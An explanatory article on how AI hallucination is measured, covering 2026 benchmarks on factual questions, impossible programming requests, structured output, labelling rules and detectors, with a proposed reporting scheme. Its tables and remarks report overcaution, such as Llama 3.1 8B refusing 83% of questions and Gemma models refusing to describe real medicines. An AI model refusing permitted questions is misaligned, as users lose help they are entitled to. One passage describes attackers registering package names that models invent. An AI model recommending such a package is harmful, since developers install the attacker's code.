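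Since developers rarely publish their training data, Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. For each test, they generate 5,000 new short questions from it, along with 250 that need longer answers. They also ask about thousands of made-up animals, medicines, businesses and other things. The table shows results for three of the 13 models they tested, which date from 2024. The first four columns of results are for the short questions.

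| Model | Refused | Correct | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempted answers | Accepted a non-existent thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 48% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% | 42% |

Bang and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate from attempted answers only, which gives GPT-4o a slightly lower rate than the smallest Llama model. But GPT-4o attempted far more questions, so as a share of all questions it gave about five times as many wrong answers and six times as many correct ones.

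The choice of denominator matters less when models rarely abstain. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models abstained on an average of 2.3% of factual questions. Ranking them by the share of all responses without a hallucination gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on attempted answers, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The choice of questions made a bigger difference. Results on the benchmark's newly generated factual questions had a correlation of only 0.29 with results on TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions.

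Some definitions leave out falsehood. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for answers that change when someone rephrases the question. A model that gives the same false birthday for a person every time would be incorrect but not hallucinating. Accuracy scores can hide this instability. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Llama 2 13B scored about 35% on a medical test across different prompt structures, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, even though changing the structure altered its answers to about 60% of the questions.

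### Impossible programming requests

Software can check part of a programming answer by trying to install and compile the code. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) defines code hallucination as code that depends on something that does not exist or on a claim that cannot be true. It distinguishes this from an ordinary bug, which a perfect debugger could fix without replacing what the code depends on.

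The benchmark has 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some name a software package that nobody has published, and others ask for something mathematically impossible. It also has 91 solvable requests, made by slightly changing impossible ones. Seventeen open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters answered all 361 requests, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses. On the impossible requests, the models hallucinated 54% of the time, refused 31% of the time and otherwise gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused a solvable request only once in 1,547 responses.

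Dasu and colleagues also recorded when a programmer's tools would reveal each hallucination.

| Type of request | Fails to parse, install, import or compile | Could run, but a claim about it is false | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible task | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Non-existent package or feature | 79% | 18% | 2% |
| All hallucinations | 49% | 43% | 8% |

An automatic check would therefore catch about half of these hallucinations, but that share depends heavily on the mix of requests. A developer who tested the check only on non-existent packages would greatly overestimate how well it works on impossible algorithms.

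A package name can also pass an existence check by accident. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool. Attackers can also register names that models tend to invent. The installation command then works, so the output becomes admissible, but the command installs the attacker's code.

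The study's overall rates depend on what it counts as a hallucination. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the request might be impossible and then wrote the code anyway. MiniMax-M3 used its whole output limit on reasoning for 28 of the 361 requests and never gave an answer. Dasu and colleagues count these cases as hallucinations, which adds about five percentage points to the model's rate of 23%. An empty answer contains no false statement, so counting these cases separately would describe the failure better.

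### Format compliance and correct values

Tests of structured output can measure admissibility and truth on the same answers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON records that follow a schema, a list of required fields and their types. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting transcripts, all supplied as text.

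On the Wikipedia passages, more than 99.9% of GPT-5.4's records followed the schema, but only 82.5% of their values were correct and 48.6% of the records were entirely correct. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on transcripts. In one transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35. A model entered "25 to 35", an error that no schema check would catch.

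These figures understate how many values are true, because the scoring requires an exact match. A model gets no credit for entering "United States" where the reference has "American", or for listing correct items in a different order. The benchmark's makers also built one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on Wikipedia passages.

The value score also mixes in format errors, since a record that breaks the schema scores zero on every value. GPT-OSS-20B scored 69.3% on Wikipedia passages, 13 points below GPT-5.4, but only 85.8% of its records followed the schema. Dividing each model's value score by its share of records that followed the schema gives about 81% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83% for GPT-5.4. Most of the gap therefore comes from format failures. Fixing the format might not close the gap completely, because the records that failed may also have been the hardest.

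In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had models turn 995 messages, such as requests for sick leave, into JSON, with and without enforcing a schema. In both conditions, the prompt contained the schema and an example. The table shows the combined results for all the models they tested.

| Result | Prompt only | Prompt and enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
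| Unusable outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement eliminated nearly all the unusable outputs, so a benchmark that measured only format compliance would have shown a clear improvement. But the number of correct outputs didn't increase, and the number of wrong values rose. Some of that rise was expected, because outputs that had been unusable now contained values to count. Some models also got worse, however. The number of completely correct outputs from DeepSeek-R1 14B fell from 433 to 364.

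Enforcing a schema does not always make more records follow it either. When Singh and colleagues tried enforcement with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of GPT-5.4's records that followed the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### How labelling rules change the results

Researchers who want to measure truth often label answers automatically by comparing them with a short reference answer. This can measure support instead. Suppose the reference for the schoolteacher's birthday is "23 October", and a model replies "23 October. She taught history." Both statements are true, but the reference doesn't support the second one.

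*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) measured the effect of this mismatch. The researchers collected answers from three small models to 300 questions. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual errors, and a second person labelled 300 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then labelled the same answers automatically in several ways. The table gives the share of each model's answers that each method labelled as hallucinated, calculated from the human rates and the reported differences.

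| Labelling method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, factual errors | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, support in the reference | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual errors | 38% | 47% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support in the reference | 45% | 48% | 54% |
| Model trained to detect whether the reference implies the answer | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 31% | 30% | 28% |

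Telling GPT-5.4 to judge answers for factual errors instead of support cut the hallucination rate it reported for Mistral 7B from 99% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.7's rates stayed close to the human rates under both instructions, so two capable judges can apply different standards when given the same wording. In a further test, removing the extra details from answers cut the share of factually correct answers that a support-based judge labelled as hallucinated from 52.9% to 23.2%.

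The overlap method reversed the human annotator's ranking, which had the fewest errors in Gemma's answers and the most in Mistral's. This shows that an automatic label can hide a difference of 13 percentage points. It isn't evidence that Mistral is better, because the overlap method's three rates differ only slightly and the researchers tuned its threshold separately for each model.

### Tests of hallucination detectors

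Benchmarks for hallucination detectors have the same problems. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare these benchmarks by where the errors came from, which types of error the labels distinguish and how much text each label covers. Many of the benchmarks use a single yes-or-no label, which puts contradictions of the source and unsupported additions in the same category.

The amount of text each label covers can greatly change a score. In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the metric and on whether the benchmark labels characters, words, names or sentences. Human annotators also draw boundaries differently. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 answers in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. In 22% of the cases where two people had marked different text, one person's selection lay inside the other's.

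Belikova and Rykov propose a metric that gives full credit for marking part of a hallucinated passage. On a set of these partial selections, it scored 1.00, whereas a metric that requires identical boundaries scored 0.03. However, a detector that marks a single character in each passage also scores 1.00, so they recommend reporting the new metric alongside one that measures overlap.

Detectors can also score well by exploiting the way a benchmark was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Four of the datasets put pre-written answers in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of the four, a simple comparison of the wording of hallucinated and reference answers scored 0.98 without any information from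 inside the model. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model generated its own answers.

Results were mixed on the other two datasets, where models wrote the answers freely. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older detector both scored 0.91, but the comparison of wording scored 0.77, so part of their success may still come from surface features. On RAGTruth, where answers are based on retrieved documents, most detectors scored close to chance. According to the paper's text, all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

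A detector's score on prewritten errors is therefore weak evidence that it will catch a particular system's errors. Anyone planning to use a filter should test it on outputs from the system it will protect.

### A reporting scheme

These results suggest that an evaluation should keep each type of failure separate, in this order:

1. **Set the standards.** Before the test, publish the format rule, the reference for truth and its date, and any source documents that the answers must follow.
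2. **Set abstentions aside.** Count explicit refusals before applying the format rule, since the rule may not allow "I don't know".
3. **Check admissibility.** Apply the rule to everything else, and count empty and unfinished outputs separately from complete ones that break the rule.
4. **Label truth.** Compare each admissible answer with the reference.
5. **Label support.** If the system had a source, record whether the source supports each admissible answer, including the false ones.
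6. **Repeat after every intervention.** Report the same counts before and after each mask, filter or retry.

Truth and support need separate labels because an output can have one without the other. In the Olympics example, "Paris" is true but unsupported, and "Cape Town" is supported but false.

Publishing counts as well as percentages lets readers choose the denominator. System B's 25 false answers are 25% of all questions, 28% of the answers it gave and 71% of the responses that were not correct. Any of these percentages could appear in a report as the "hallucination rate".

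The test should also include questions with no admissible true answer. In some cases no true answer exists, as with a question about an invented animal. In others a true answer exists but the format rule excludes it, as when a form offers only "single", "married" and "divorced" for someone who is widowed. If a mask allows only those three entries, the system will be wrong every time, regardless of its training. Adding "none of these" to the list lets it give a correct reply.

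Evaluations should count results on unanswerable questions separately, because otherwise the overall error rate depends on how many of them the test contains. They should also include similar questions that have answers, like the solvable requests in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark. Without such controls, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Bang and colleagues found that Gemma models refused to describe invented medicines but also refused to describe real ones.

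### Labelling costs, disputed truth and borderline cases

Labelling truth and support by hand is expensive, but evaluators don't need to label every answer. A program can check the format, and people can then label a random sample of the admissible answers. If about a quarter of the admissible answers are false, 300 labelled answers are enough to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Measuring rare errors or comparing similar systems requires a larger sample.

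A model can label the rest if someone checks its labels against human labels that use the intended standard. Dasu and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 138 responses and found 94% agreement on whether each was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. Valjakka and colleagues' results show that even a leading model needs this check.

People may also disagree about what is true, and facts change. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that every benchmark state its "reference world model", meaning the set of facts it treats as true, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. This makes labels reproducible without settling disputes about the facts, because people who reject the reference can still agree on whether an answer matches it. Answers to questions on which the accepted sources disagree can go into a separate category instead of counting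 as true or false.

Reference answers may contain mistakes. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of their automatically generated reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct. Even a perfect model would therefore lose about 3% of its marks.

Finer categories also produce more borderline cases. In Dasu and colleagues' study, the judge and the human annotator agreed on the type of behaviour, such as confident invention or invention with a warning, for only 67% of the responses that both considered hallucinations. Evaluators can use a few broad categories and report a range of counts to cover the cases that annotators cannot settle. Suppose annotators disagree about 6 of system B's 90 answers, 3 of which were originally counted as true and 3 as false. B then has between 22 and 28 false answers, still far more than A's 5.
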